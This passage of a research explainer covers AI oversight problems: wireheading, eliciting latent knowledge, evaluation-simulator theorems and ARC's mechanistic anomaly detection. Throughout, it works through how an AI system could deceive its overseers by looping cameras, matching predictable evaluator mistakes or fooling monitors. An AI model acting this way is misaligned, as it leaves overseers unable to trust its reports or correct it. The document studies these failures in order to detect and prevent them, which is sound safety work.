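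Taylor et al. (2016) considered how to give an agent the goal of putting a sandwich in a room. They expected that a sufficiently capable system could fool even elaborate sensors all at once, so they looked for a goal defined over its world model. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the agent watches, and the state the agent then believes it is in becomes the goal state, G. The agent summarises any state s by a short list of features, φ(s), and its utility is higher the closer those features are to the goal's:

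U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖².

The features have to distinguish a real sandwich from a trick in which the agent puts a photograph in front of the camera, puts a rock on the scale, and fools the person into pressing a button. The current readings are the same in both cases, but moving the camera would expose the photograph. Features that help predict future readings are therefore likely to differ between the two cases.

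This does not work for a delusion box, which could supply the right reading after every possible action. Taylor et al. suggest also requiring the features to change slowly. Just before the agent enters its virtual world, it could still back out and see that there is no sandwich, so the features at that point are far from those of a state with a real sandwich. If they can only change slowly, they must still be far from those of a real sandwich once the delusion begins. Taylor et al. leave the idea for further study. But a real sandwich also arrives suddenly, so a strict limit on sudden changes could blur the difference between having a sandwich and not having one.

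### Easy and hard versions

Abram Demski, in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, separates an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. In the easy problem, an agent gains by changing the program that scores it, which Schmidhuber's method is designed to prevent. The hard problem arises when the goal is something like a person's approval of a plan. The designers then have to choose a measure of how much the person likes the plan, and the agent can usually manipulate that measure.

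The delusion box also has an easy and a hard version. In the easy version, the agent's model represents the box correctly, so a model-based utility function assigns no value to what the box displays. The hard version arises because no agent has a perfect model of the world. The agent may reach a situation that its model classifies as success but that is a delusion of a kind the model does not represent.

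Learning the goal from examples doesn't remove the difficulty. Demski imagines an agent that learns a model of the world purely by prediction, while a separate classifier learns from human labels which states of the model count as building a bridge. This agent could reject a new trick because it doesn't involve building a bridge. But a classifier that picks out the situations people labelled as bridge-building will fit the labels at least as well as the intended one. Demski tentatively suggests having people also judge imaginary cases in which nobody is labelling anything, which would require the AI system to explain its hypotheses in terms they understand.

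### Whose variables

Even an agent with an excellent model of the world needs to know which variables in that model the overseer cares about. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that there may be no definite answer, because people's values concern things in their own models of the world. We want other people to be happy, not just to look happy to us, but we have to infer their happiness. Our models may also contain things that don't exist. If a person wants ghosts to be happy, there are no real ghosts for an AI system to make happy, and convincing the person that the ghosts are happy wouldn't satisfy the wish.

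Wentworth represents a person as an agent that maximises expected utility in a causal model where most of the variables are latent. An AI system that adopts the person's model will inherit its mistakes, but a better model may lack the variables the person values. The problem is to find which things in the world, if any, correspond to those variables, and to say what "correspond" means.

Suppose the system asks people to rank pictures of possible worlds. They will rank a world low if the pictures show mass graves, but they may not notice a massacre that the pictures leave out. The system could conclude that they want massacres to stay out of the news. It could ask them to rank its actions instead, but they would have to predict the effects. People who lived before modern science, for example, could not have judged a proposal for genetic engineering, because nothing in their models of the world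 represented it.

Some variables are easier to match. Trees are found all over the world, and studying one helps predict what others will be like, so an AI system with a very different model could still recognise the pattern. A diamond may be almost as easy, but the overseer's variable D can still be unclear. If a thief replaces the stone with a synthetic diamond of the same quality, even a perfect record of every atom would not settle whether the diamond is still in the vault, because that depends on whether the overseer cares about that particular stone.

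Extracting a causal model from an agent also leaves open the question of whose latent variables the model uses, as the survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out. The survey describes a theorem showing that an algorithm can recover an approximate causal model from an agent's policy if the agent's utility is known and it performs nearly optimally under many changes to its environment. The survey also notes that behaviour alone cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its model, since many combinations of the two would produce the same behaviour.

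### A camera that needs repair

In the vault example so far, the camera works unless somebody interferes with it. Now suppose the lens is fogged before the agent does anything, so the morning image never shows a diamond. The agent can wipe the lens, which makes the camera work normally, or loop footage from before the lens fogged up.

| Plan | Diamond stays | Image shows a diamond | Effect with the camera held fogged | Effect with the camera held working |
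|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guard | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Wipe the lens | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Guard and wipe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Loop the camera | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

If the overseer holds the camera in its actual condition, as the natural direct effect does, no plan earns any credit. Guarding still saves the diamond on three nights in ten, but the image would be blank either way. Holding the camera at "working", as in a controlled direct effect, restores guarding's credit of 0.3.

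For this purpose, the camera is "working" if its image shows a diamond exactly when there is one. Being in its usual condition isn't enough, because the lens may have been fogged for years. Showing whatever is in front of the lens isn't enough either, because a photograph of a diamond would pass. To use the right definition, however, the overseer has to know what counts as the diamond. Dretske assigned the conditions for working in this sense to the channel, and Everitt and colleagues' "intended range" also requires knowing what counts as the diamond. The overseer also can't get the 0.3 from the blank images. It has to come from a trusted model of the vault, or from nights when somebody checks on the diamond in another way.

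Neither calculation gives credit for wiping the lens, but the repair is valuable if the overseer can act on the image. Suppose the diamond is worth 1, and calling the police in the morning costs 0.5 but always recovers a stolen diamond. With a fogged lens and no guard, the overseer keeps 0.5 by calling every morning and an average of 0.6 by never calling, so the overseer doesn't call. With a clean lens, the overseer calls only when the diamond is gone and keeps an average of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The repair is therefore worth 0.2, or 0.05 if the agent also guards the vault. If the agent looped the camera instead, a trusting overseer would never call and would keep an average of 0.6.

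*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from computing. An assistant that shares its user's goals installs software on a machine where logging is switched off. The installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user doesn't run it. If the assistant switches logging back on, the user runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, so the average value is 0.5. The best assistant therefore changes the observation process, even though the log will sometimes show that the assistant failed.

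Adding a better sensor can even make the readings look worse. Suppose the expert thief always leaves a glass replica. If the agent guards the vault, the image shows a diamond every morning, although the real one is gone one morning in ten. A gem tester that raises an alarm for glass would reduce the share of good readings from 1.0 to 0.9. The overseer would want the tester installed, but an agent rewarded for good readings has a reason to leave it out, and an agent scored with the old observation process held fixed gains nothing by installing it.

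The rule "never affect the observation process" is therefore too strong. It would forbid wiping the lens, installing the tester and even truthfully telling the overseer that the lens is fogged, since the report would change what the overseer observes.

A narrower rule would forbid only changes that leave the overseer with less information. Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person a strictly more informative observation. Looping the camera instead of doing nothing fits this definition, but so does some helpful behaviour. In one of their examples, a user must choose from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which are compatible. If the assistant can't send a message, the best it can do is hide the incompatible versions. A user who knows this policy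 learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole does not interfere, even if some of its actions do.

The theorem assumes that the person also responds optimally. In another example, an assistant needs to learn whether a user prefers machines built for graphics chips or for ordinary processors, but both available machines are built for ordinary processors. If the user simply picks whichever option looks better, the assistant does best by making one machine look as if it were built for graphics chips and watching which one the user picks. The assistant deceives the user even though it shares the user's goals completely. It would not need to do this if the user could state the preference. An overseer who judged changes to the observation process only by whether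 they help would therefore permit some deception.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, measure misleading and informing by their effect on the evaluator's errors. They compare the value the evaluator expects after seeing the observations with the true value, and record overestimates and underestimates separately. Suppose the agent guards the vault and the overseer takes a blank image to mean the diamond is gone. With a fogged lens, the overseer underestimates the result by 0.9 on average. Wiping the lens removes this error, while looping the camera replaces it with an average overestimate of 0.1, or 0.4 if nobody is guarding the vault.

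More information isn't always better by this measure either. Lang and colleagues describe an agent that installs a software package. By default, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log, so a suspicious evaluator may think the agent skipped it. Training on the evaluator's ratings can then teach the agent to produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. They call this overjustification, where the agent reduces the evaluator's underestimates of its performance but does worse by the person's true goals. They prove that if every state produces a definite observation, and such training prefers a policy that is not truly optimal to one that is, the preferred policy must either overjustify or inflate its apparent performance by causing more overestimates.

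An overseer can calculate these errors only if it knows independently whether the diamond was there. Removing the diamond and checking whether the image changes requires no such knowledge, and it would still distinguish a clean lens from looped footage.

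## Why correct feedback does not separate truth from appearance

An overseer who can't check on the diamond could ask an AI system that has better information. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train such a system to report what it knows when its trainers can't check the answers. The trainers can reward only answers that look right to them, so the system might learn to give whatever answer they would accept. They wouldn't notice this as long as they asked only about things they could judge correctly.

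### Two reporters with the same score

In this version of the vault, a model called the predictor takes the footage so far and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the predicted footage. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them in ordinary language.

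Christiano and colleagues don't define knowledge formally. Roughly, they would say that the predictor knows about tampering if some feature of its calculations reliably varies with the tampering and makes its predictions more accurate. A predictor that correctly forecasts looped footage must account for the loop somehow. It need not track the diamond after that, since the diamond no longer affects the image. But the overseer could reject the plan if the reporter just said that the footage would not show what is in the room.

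The obvious way to train the reporter is to ask it about simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it also answers harder questions correctly. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The "direct translator" finds whatever in the predictor's model corresponds to the question and puts it into words. The "human simulator" takes the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would conclude.

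In the small vault example, suppose the reporter also receives raw readings from a laser scanner beside the diamond. The readings always show whether the real diamond is there, but the overseer can't interpret them and sees only the camera image. The camera works on every training night.

| Camera | Diamond | Image | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | there | diamond | "there" | "there" |
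| Working | gone | empty vault | "gone" | "gone" |
| Looped | there | diamond | "there" | "there" |
| Looped | gone | diamond | "gone" | "there" |

Training covers only the first two rows, where "the diamond is there" and "the image shows a diamond" are always both true or both false, so even a million more such nights would not distinguish the two reporters. If the agent then loops the camera feed and leaves the vault unguarded, the translator is right every night and the simulator is right on six nights in ten. An overseer who graded them by the image would give the simulator an average score of 1.0 and the translator 0.6.

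Adding examples of crude tampering to the training data wouldn't necessarily help. If a clock in the looped footage jumps backwards, a person will notice, so the simulator will report the loop too. The simulator gives a wrong answer only when the tampering is good enough to fool a person.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues turned this problem into a set of definitions and theorems in June 2026. They use two causal models, one of the world as it is and one of the world as the system believes it to be. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value. It is honest if it gives the value that the system considers most probable. If x is what the system observes and P_A is probability according to its own model, an answer y about a variable Y is honest when

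P_A(Y = y | x) ≥ P_A(Y = y′ | x) for every other value y′.

Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee follows them on one of their mistakes, the call is honest but not truthful. Another referee wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes, so he overrules a correct report. His call is also honest but not truthful. The first referee lacked information, while the second had it but used a bad model of the world.

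Without these two problems, honesty and truthfulness coincide. The proof relies on Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt's theorem that a sufficiently capable agent must have a nearly correct causal model of its environment. If the agent's observations settle the value of Y, the correct model gives the true value a probability of 1. A sufficiently capable agent's model then gives the true value a probability above ½, so the agent's best guess is true. The theorem covers almost all environments in which the best decision depends on the facts and the decision affects only the reward. It doesn't cover a reporter whose answers change what it is asked about.

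Rewarding true answers also encourages honesty, as long as someone can tell which answers are true. If a referee earned a reward for every call that an infallible video check confirmed, his best policy would be to make the call he thought most likely to be correct.

Economists also design rewards for honesty. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. But this works because the auctioneer hands the object to the winner in every auction. A reporter has to remain honest after training, when its answers no longer affect what it gains.

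### When the overseer's mistakes are predictable

Usually nobody has an infallible check, so Friedl and colleagues add the overseer's verdict to the diagram. The reporter gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for a reporter that always gives the answer it expects the overseer to believe. This is a more general name for the human simulator, because the evaluation might come from a program.

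The overseer makes a learnable mistake if, given what the reporter observes in some training situation, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Theorem 5.1 states that if the overseer makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent, meaning one whose policy is optimal in every training situation, is a dishonest evaluation simulator. This is because an optimal policy has to match the most probable verdict. When the mistake is learnable, that verdict is false, but a capable agent with enough information believes the truth, so it gives an answer it considers false.

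Suppose the expert thief comes to the vault on one training night in ten and swaps the diamond for a glass replica. The overseer sees a diamond in the image and marks "there" as correct, while the reporter can tell from the scanner that it is glass. On average, an honest reporter scores 0.9 and a simulator scores 1.0. The overseer's answer is still the best guess for anyone who sees only the image.

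Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the overseer presses the wrong button one time in twenty, the reporter can't predict when, so honest answers earn 0.95 on average and false ones 0.05. A mistake that is only partly predictable may also be harmless. If replicas fooled the overseer only 40% of the time, the reporter would still earn more by answering "gone" for a replica.

The proof applies to situations that occur in training. It doesn't determine what the reporter would say about a kind of tampering it had never encountered. It also assumes exact optimality, which real training doesn't reach. Christiano and colleagues had noted in 2021 that training would favour the simulator if people made mistakes, because the simulator copies them. But they thought that a method with some built-in preference for the translator could tolerate a small number of errors, and they suggested several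 ways to reduce the number:

- penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better;
- train an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong;
- find the few examples that most influence the reporter's behaviour in confusing cases, and label them again or discard them;
- use methods that learn from fewer examples, since a reporter that needs only 10,000 can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000.

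They considered errors in the data a more tractable problem than the one that remains when the data are perfect.

### When the overseer is right throughout training

Theorem 5.2 deals with perfect data. Suppose the overseer makes no mistakes in training but would make some in a situation outside it. If a training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof goes as follows:

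1. In training, the verdict always matches the truth, so a goal of giving true answers and a goal of matching the verdict have the same optimal policies. Friedl and colleagues call such an environment ambiguous between the two goals.
2. Take a reporter that is optimal for matching the verdict in every situation, inside and outside training.
3. By step 1, this reporter is also optimal for giving true answers in training, so no training score can count against it.
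4. In the outside situation where the overseer is wrong, the reporter gives the overseer's wrong answer.
5. A method that might produce any of the capable reporters might therefore produce this one.

They illustrate the theorem with a system that judges whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples and gets every one right. The system could learn to recognise either correct code or code that the engineer would call correct. The two differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where people would most want help.

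The jammed wind gauge from the same paper illustrates both theorems. If the gauge jams during training and the overseer grades answers by it, the system can learn the mistake and Theorem 5.1 applies. If the gauge jams only after training, a system that learned to report the wind and one that learned to predict the gauge's reading have identical records until it jams.

The theorem shows only that training may produce the simulator, not how likely this is. The result is less surprising than "impossibility" suggests, because it follows mostly from the condition that the method is indifferent. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all its developers know, it might produce either. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and one might reliably favour honesty. But developers who can't show that theirs does have no guarantee of an honest agent,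 however good their feedback was.

The theorem therefore does not rule out two kinds of method. One selects among capable reporters that score equally well. The other uses information about the system's internals as well as its answers.

### One shared set of variables

Friedl and colleagues assume that the overseer and the system have the same variables in their models, and that every question refers unambiguously to one of those variables. The meaning of "the diamond" is therefore fixed, and the only open question is whether the reporter gives the true answer or the one that matches the verdict. Their results show that correct feedback is not enough to separate the two even in this favourable case.

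Christiano and colleagues were most concerned with cases where the person's and the predictor's variables differ. A person might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space. Translating between these is fairly easy, since the reporter can search the points for the diamond, but they worried more about models whose concepts have no clean relation to human ones. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that if nothing in the system's model corresponds to the question, it may be hard even to say what an honest answer would be, which is a form of the pointers problem.

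### Labelling harder cases

If the two reporters differ only on looped nights, one could include looped nights in training and have somebody open the vault to label them. Theorem 5.2 would then no longer apply to that kind of loop, though it would still apply to any other deception that would fool the overseer and did not occur in training.

Christiano and colleagues considered having a person tamper with the vault and then label the result. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find, and the tamperer exploits one of them. An observer who checks only three others will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates this observer will be marked wrong. But a reporter that imitates a very careful person could check all hundred. It would pass the training and still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understood.

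The next proposal was to have AI assistants teach the operator more physics. The operator could then judge more cases, but training a predictor may take fewer resources than teaching people the same things, so the predictor could still know more than the operator. The last proposal was to search for the model of the world that would help people predict best and have them adopt it. That model might contain no variable for a diamond, and people would not know how to use it to label anything.

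*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) analyses the limits of evaluation by grouping situations that an evaluator can't tell apart. An overseer who sees only the image puts the last two rows of the vault table in the same group. The paper's remedies are to let the evaluator make finer distinctions, as learning to read the scanner would, or to add a source of information that the evaluated system doesn't control, such as a person sent to look in the vault.

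### Preferring one reporter to another

A designer can also add a training penalty that does not depend on whether the answers are right. Christiano and colleagues tried to find a penalty that would always favour the translator, but they constructed a counterexample to each one they proposed.

| What training rewards | Why the translator might win | How the simulator could win |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | It needs definitions of a few human concepts, not a whole model of human reasoning | The predictor's model is so detailed that the definitions become longer than the model of a person |
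| Speed | It reuses conclusions the predictor has already reached | The human reasoning needed for the training questions is easy |
| Relying on early steps in the predictor's calculation | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the image | The predictor works out what people will believe before it works out whether there is a theft |
| Consistency across many cases | The simulator considers each case separately | The simulator learns to pass the consistency checks |

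The Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, illustrates the problem with simplicity. Suppose observers see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and explain the changes by objects that move and collide. To say whether an object is present, a translator has to store the object's exact pattern of cells, which gets longer in proportion to the object's size. The rules the observers expect objects to follow get longer more slowly, so if the objects are large enough, imitating the observers is simpler than translating.

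In the third counterexample, a cautious robber tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the tampering is done, the predictor can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it can't yet predict whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers as early as possible will therefore report that the diamond is safe.

These counterexamples show that a penalty can fail, but they don't show that it usually does. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, and they thought that penalties on computing time and inconsistency might still lead to one. The Alignment Research Center also invited public proposals in early 2022. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, but most of the proposals explored approaches it had already considered.

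Experiments from 2023 give some evidence about what ordinary training favours. Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones, and the strong models corrected some of the weak models' mistakes and copied others. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), who cite these experiments in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, think that systematic mistakes, such as rewarding agreement with the user, are the most likely to survive.

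Their own method labels each training example with how reliable its evaluator is, then asks the model to answer for an ideal evaluator. In one experiment, a model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. The prompt stated how easily an imaginary evaluator was swayed. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on that level. After training, the researchers set the level to zero, which the model had never seen. It accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the labels. Three of nine training runs failed to improve.

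This is a much easier problem than the looped camera. Training rewarded the right answer whenever the stated level was below 1, so the model had seen many examples in which honesty earned reward. The researchers could also describe the evaluator's weakness because they had built it in. An overseer who doesn't know which deceptions would work can't use that information to label examples. "Answer for an ideal evaluator" can also be read in more than one way, since training never shows what such an evaluator would say about a case that fools everybody.

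### Looking inside the system

Friedl and colleagues' theorems concern training based on a system's answers. A method that could read the system's beliefs might detect the simulator, because the simulator's answer on a looped night conflicts with its own best guess.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) takes a step towards this by training probes, classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect statements the model believes are false. On long tasks from SHADE-Arena, a test of whether monitors can catch sabotage by AI agents, the best probes outperformed monitors that were far more expensive to run and saw only the agents' text. However, a probe also learns from examples. If false statements in its training cases always come with some other feature, such as an intention to persuade, the probe could learn to detect that feature instead. It would then be unclear what the probe measures, just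 as correct feedback can leave it unclear which of two goals a model has learned. To test such methods, *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) trains models to hide software flaws when they think the overseer doesn't know about them.

*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) argues that no probe on a language model's internal representations can capture truth in general. The argument adapts Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. It rules out a probe that works for every sentence, including sentences about the probe's own verdict. An overseer who only wants to know whether a diamond is in a vault could use a much less general probe.

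Another reply tries to make the system state its beliefs as it makes predictions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) discusses a proposed "Scientist AI" that describes observed and latent facts in the same language, so that what it learns about the meaning of checkable statements should carry over to uncheckable ones. It must also state the latent facts its predictions rely on. Training penalises it if the stated facts don't help it predict or if their probabilities are inconsistent.

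This penalizes a false statement only if it leads to worse predictions. Once the camera feed is looped, the image is the same whether or not the diamond is there, so a false statement about the diamond would have to worsen some other prediction to be penalized, such as what a visitor will find on opening the vault. The paper also concedes that the system could hold beliefs it can't put into words, and these might never appear in its explanations.

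## Asking whether a good reading has its normal cause

A model may have beliefs that it can't put into words, but it still calculates each prediction somehow. The calculation is probably different when it predicts a good image because the diamond will stay than when it predicts one because somebody will loop the camera. In November 2022, ARC proposed that overseers look for this difference by working out why the model predicts good readings in trusted cases, where nobody has tampered with anything, and then checking whether the same explanation covers a new case. This method, which ARC calls mechanistic anomaly detection, doesn't need a reporter.

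Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this task looks for unusual causes of a good reading. The image may show a diamond because there is one, even if the input is unusual because it is the snowiest night in a century, or it may show one because of a loop on a night that looks like any other. ARC states the problem in terms of a function f, such as the probability the model gives to a good image. On trusted cases, f varies around its average, E[f], for certain reasons. For a new case x, the question is how much of the difference f(x) − E[f] those reasons account for.

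### Explaining a pattern without understanding it

ARC wants an explanation that starts from the numbers in the finished model and shows how they produce the pattern in its predictions. The pattern is very specific. Millions of pixels have to be right, views from different cameras have to be consistent, and the diamond has to look the same from one frame to the next. It doesn't help to say that the developers trained the model to match reality and that in reality diamonds stay put, because the same training also rewards the model for predicting looped footage correctly.

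Nobody could expect to prove that a large model behaves this way, so ARC looks for something weaker, a heuristic argument. This kind of argument treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection, which then changes the estimate. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) gives a small example.

In the Game of Life, a glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. Suppose scientists see only the readings of two sensors on the grid, A and B, which are 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If the two were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of time steps, but it does so on 0.01%. The scientists train a model that reproduces these readings. They don't know that it does this by filling a grid with random cells and applying the rules of the game.

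A heuristic argument about this model could go as follows:

1. Treat every cell as independent of the others. The two sensors then have nothing to do with each other, and the estimate is 0.0001%.
2. Add that the five cells of a glider sometimes appear by chance at the start, with a probability of about 0.004% for each position.
3. Add that a glider usually meets nothing on its way, so one that starts on the right diagonal passes A and reaches B 100 steps later.

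The estimate is now about 0.004%, which is still too low but 40 times higher than before. When the sensors next fire 100 steps apart, a program can check whether the five cells appeared and the path was clear. If so, the explanation covers this case. The scientists can use this check without learning what a glider is, and ARC hopes that overseers could do the same with a model too large for anyone to understand.

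Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) keep ARC's question but replace heuristic arguments with something easier to calculate. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, they make small random changes to a model's weights and measure whether its errors on a new input rise and fall together with its errors on trusted inputs.

### The worst case over sets of reasons

A model usually has several reasons for predicting a good reading. Even carefully chosen training data may include a little tampering, so tampering may be one of those reasons, and the overseer may not know which one it is. ARC's rule is designed for this situation. In the simplest version, where each good reading has exactly one reason, it works as follows:

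1. Work out what share of the good readings in training each reason accounts for. Call the shares p₁ to p_N, so that they add up to 1.
2. Choose a small number ε that is larger than the total share of all the bad reasons could be.
3. Call a set of reasons "plausibly good" if their shares add up to at least 1 − ε.
4. For a new case, find the plausibly good set that explains the least of the good reading. If it explains little or nothing, treat the reading as suspicious.

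Suppose ε is 0.002, so a plausibly good set must account for at least 0.998 of the good readings. Suppose also that thieves visit one vault often and another rarely.

| Reason for a good reading | Share in the busy vault | Share in the quiet vault |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | 0.6 | 0.9985 |
| A clever defence stops a thief | 0.399 | 0.0005 |
| Somebody tampers with the sensors | 0.001 | 0.001 |

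In the busy vault, a plausibly good set has to include both of the top two reasons. Without the stopped thefts it reaches at most 0.601, and without the nights when nobody comes it reaches at most 0.4. It can leave out tampering, because the other two add up to 0.999. The rule therefore flags only tampering.

In the quiet vault, nights when nobody comes account for 99.85% of the good readings, which is enough to make a plausibly good set on their own. Such a set can therefore leave out both the clever defence and the tampering, and the rule flags both.

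Changing ε would not help. With one reason per reading, the rule flags a reading exactly when its reason has a share of ε or less. To flag tampering in the quiet vault, ε must be at least 0.001, but then the rule also flags a defence with a share of 0.0005. The rule can separate good reasons from bad ones only if the good ones were more common in training.

The overseer could stage some thefts and add the nights when guards stop them to the training data. This works for defences that people can stage, but not for those that only a very capable AI system could carry out, because such a system might also be able to fool whoever labels the data.

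The rule can even flag ordinary nights. If a billion equally common mechanisms keep objects in place, and ε is one in a billion, each mechanism is as rare as the tampering the rule has to catch. ARC considers this manageable because the overseer could clean the data further and lower ε, or have the AI system choose plans that rely on the various mechanisms about as often as the training cases did.

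The rule also depends on what counts as a separate reason. "Nobody came, on a date other than today's" accounts for every quiet night in training but not for tonight. If the overseer may divide reasons this way, some plausibly good set of reasons will always fail to explain the new case, and the rule will flag everything. ARC has two ideas for preventing this. An argument that never uses the date could count as covering tonight too, or the overseer could start from one explanation that doesn't mention dates and only remove parts of it.

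A reader of ARC's proposal objected that the important cases are typically those where we want an AI system to do something for an unusual reason. ARC accepts that flagging clever defences is a severe problem, and it proposed a repair. It also replies that a system limited to familiar mechanisms could still do superhuman work, and that flagging unusual cases for people to examine is enough for some purposes.

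### Locating the diamond with two sensors

The normal cause of a good image includes everything that led up to it, such as no thief having come. With a single camera, ARC sees no way to pick out the diamond's safety from the rest of this history. It therefore adds a pressure plate under the diamond:

```
no theft → diamond safe → camera
 defence → diamond safe → plate

tampering → camera
tampering → plate
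```

If we trace the causes of the two readings back from the sensors, the first shared cause we reach is normally the diamond being safe. ARC also calls this the latest common cause, because it is the last one in time. The idea is to define the diamond's safety as whatever this shared cause is. Anything that happened before it doesn't matter, so a new way of protecting the diamond should pass.

To turn this into a test, ARC looks for partial explanations that meet the following conditions:

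- They account for at least 1 − ε of the correlation between the two sensors in training.
- They account for the camera's reading in the new case.
- They account for the plate's reading in the new case.

The test then takes the partial explanation that explains the least of the sensors' agreement in the new case. If an explanation meets all three conditions but leaves the agreement unexplained, the test flags the reading.

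Suppose a new defence saves the diamond. A partial explanation of the camera's reading has to include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety. It must already include the links from the diamond's safety to both sensors, because they account for the correlation in training. Together, these links explain why the sensors agree, so the reading passes. But suppose one person has taped a photograph to the lens and another has separately put a rock on the plate. An explanation can trace each reading to its own fake without explaining why the two agree, so the test flags the reading.

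The same test should help the scientists in the Game of Life. The worst-case rule would flag gliders from a glider gun, a structure that emits one glider after another, because the rule's explanation involves gliders forming by chance at the start. With the repair, these gliders should pass because each one still travels from A to B. Two different gliders that happen to hit the sensors 100 steps apart should fail. ARC hopes, with less confidence, that a glider will also pass if it gets through only because a machine clears debris out of its path.

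The need for a further reading also appears in statistics. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) gives each variable a true value and a recorded one. A measurement anomaly changes only the record, while a mechanistic anomaly changes the true value and whatever that value affects. The paper uses "mechanistic" for a change in the world, whereas ARC uses it for a change in how a model reaches its output. In the vault, looping the camera would be a measurement anomaly and a new defence would be a mechanistic one. ARC's first rule did not distinguish between the two.

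Suhr and colleagues show that no data can distinguish the two kinds of anomaly at a variable that affects nothing else in the model, if both kinds produce the same range of odd values. When a variable does affect others, those effects provide more evidence. If a value is surprising given its causes but consistent with its effects, it is probably real. If it is consistent with neither, the record is probably wrong. Suhr and colleagues prove that data almost always determine how often each kind of anomaly occurs at such a variable, if the causal graph and the normal relations are known, there are no hidden common causes, and the relations are polynomials with Gaussian noise.

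### One robber and a perfect copy

Suppose a single robber fakes both readings. The readings then have a common cause, the robber's plan, so they would pass a test that checked only for a common cause.

ARC's test is stricter because it requires the agreement to have the same source as it had in training. Tampering accounted for almost none of the correlation in training, so a partial explanation can include the links from the robber's plan to each reading and still leave out tampering's contribution to the correlation. The agreement then remains unexplained, and the test flags the reading.

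But this requires separating the claim that the plan produced a good image and a good weight from the claim that it made the two agree. That is hard, because the first claim seems to imply the second. A correlation is a property of many nights, and ARC concedes that it isn't clear what it means for a single night. ARC believed the claims could be separated for one type of heuristic argument, cumulant propagation, which works out averages, variances and correlations at each stage of a calculation from those at the stage before. It did not know whether they could be separated for other types.

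Suhr and colleagues' method has more trouble with a coordinated fake. It assumes that anomalies are rare and independent, so it treats one anomaly as more likely than two. If a robber alters the record of a variable and the record of its effect so that they match, the method will tend to attribute both records to one real change. Independence is usually a fair assumption for faulty sensors, but a robber has a reason to falsify both records at once.

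A perfect copy poses a different problem. Suppose the robber leaves a replica that matches the diamond atom for atom. The camera and the plate both respond to it as they would to the original, and the object on the plate is still the common cause of both readings. If the overseer looks only at the agreement between tonight's two readings, the replica passes.

ARC rejects the replica because a different regularity, the agreement between yesterday's readings and today's, has an abnormal cause. Normally the diamond stays the same overnight because small disturbances don't rearrange its atoms. Here, somebody engineered an enormous disturbance to leave the same arrangement behind. To catch the replica, the overseer therefore has to ask both why the sensors agree and why the diamond looks the same as it did yesterday.

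ARC works through similar cases with a strawberry. A strawberry that a robot picks in a field should count as real, even if robots have never picked one before. An atomic copy doesn't count, because the copying machine is the reason its colour, shape and flavour occur together. A berry from a plant grown from a synthesised copy of a strawberry's genome doesn't count either. Christiano first thought the verdict on the atomic copy was a flaw, but came to think it was right. If he asked an AI system to take him somewhere, he would not want it to kill him and assemble a perfect copy at the destination.

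As with the synthetic diamond, how to judge a copy of the diamond depends on whether the overseer cares about that particular stone. The overseer has to use that preference to choose which regularities to explain, and can't derive the choice from the model's calculations.

### Two ways to pass the same test

So far we have assumed that if a reading can arise in two ways, some efficient program can tell which one occurred. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022) gives a reason to doubt this, based on a test for prime numbers.

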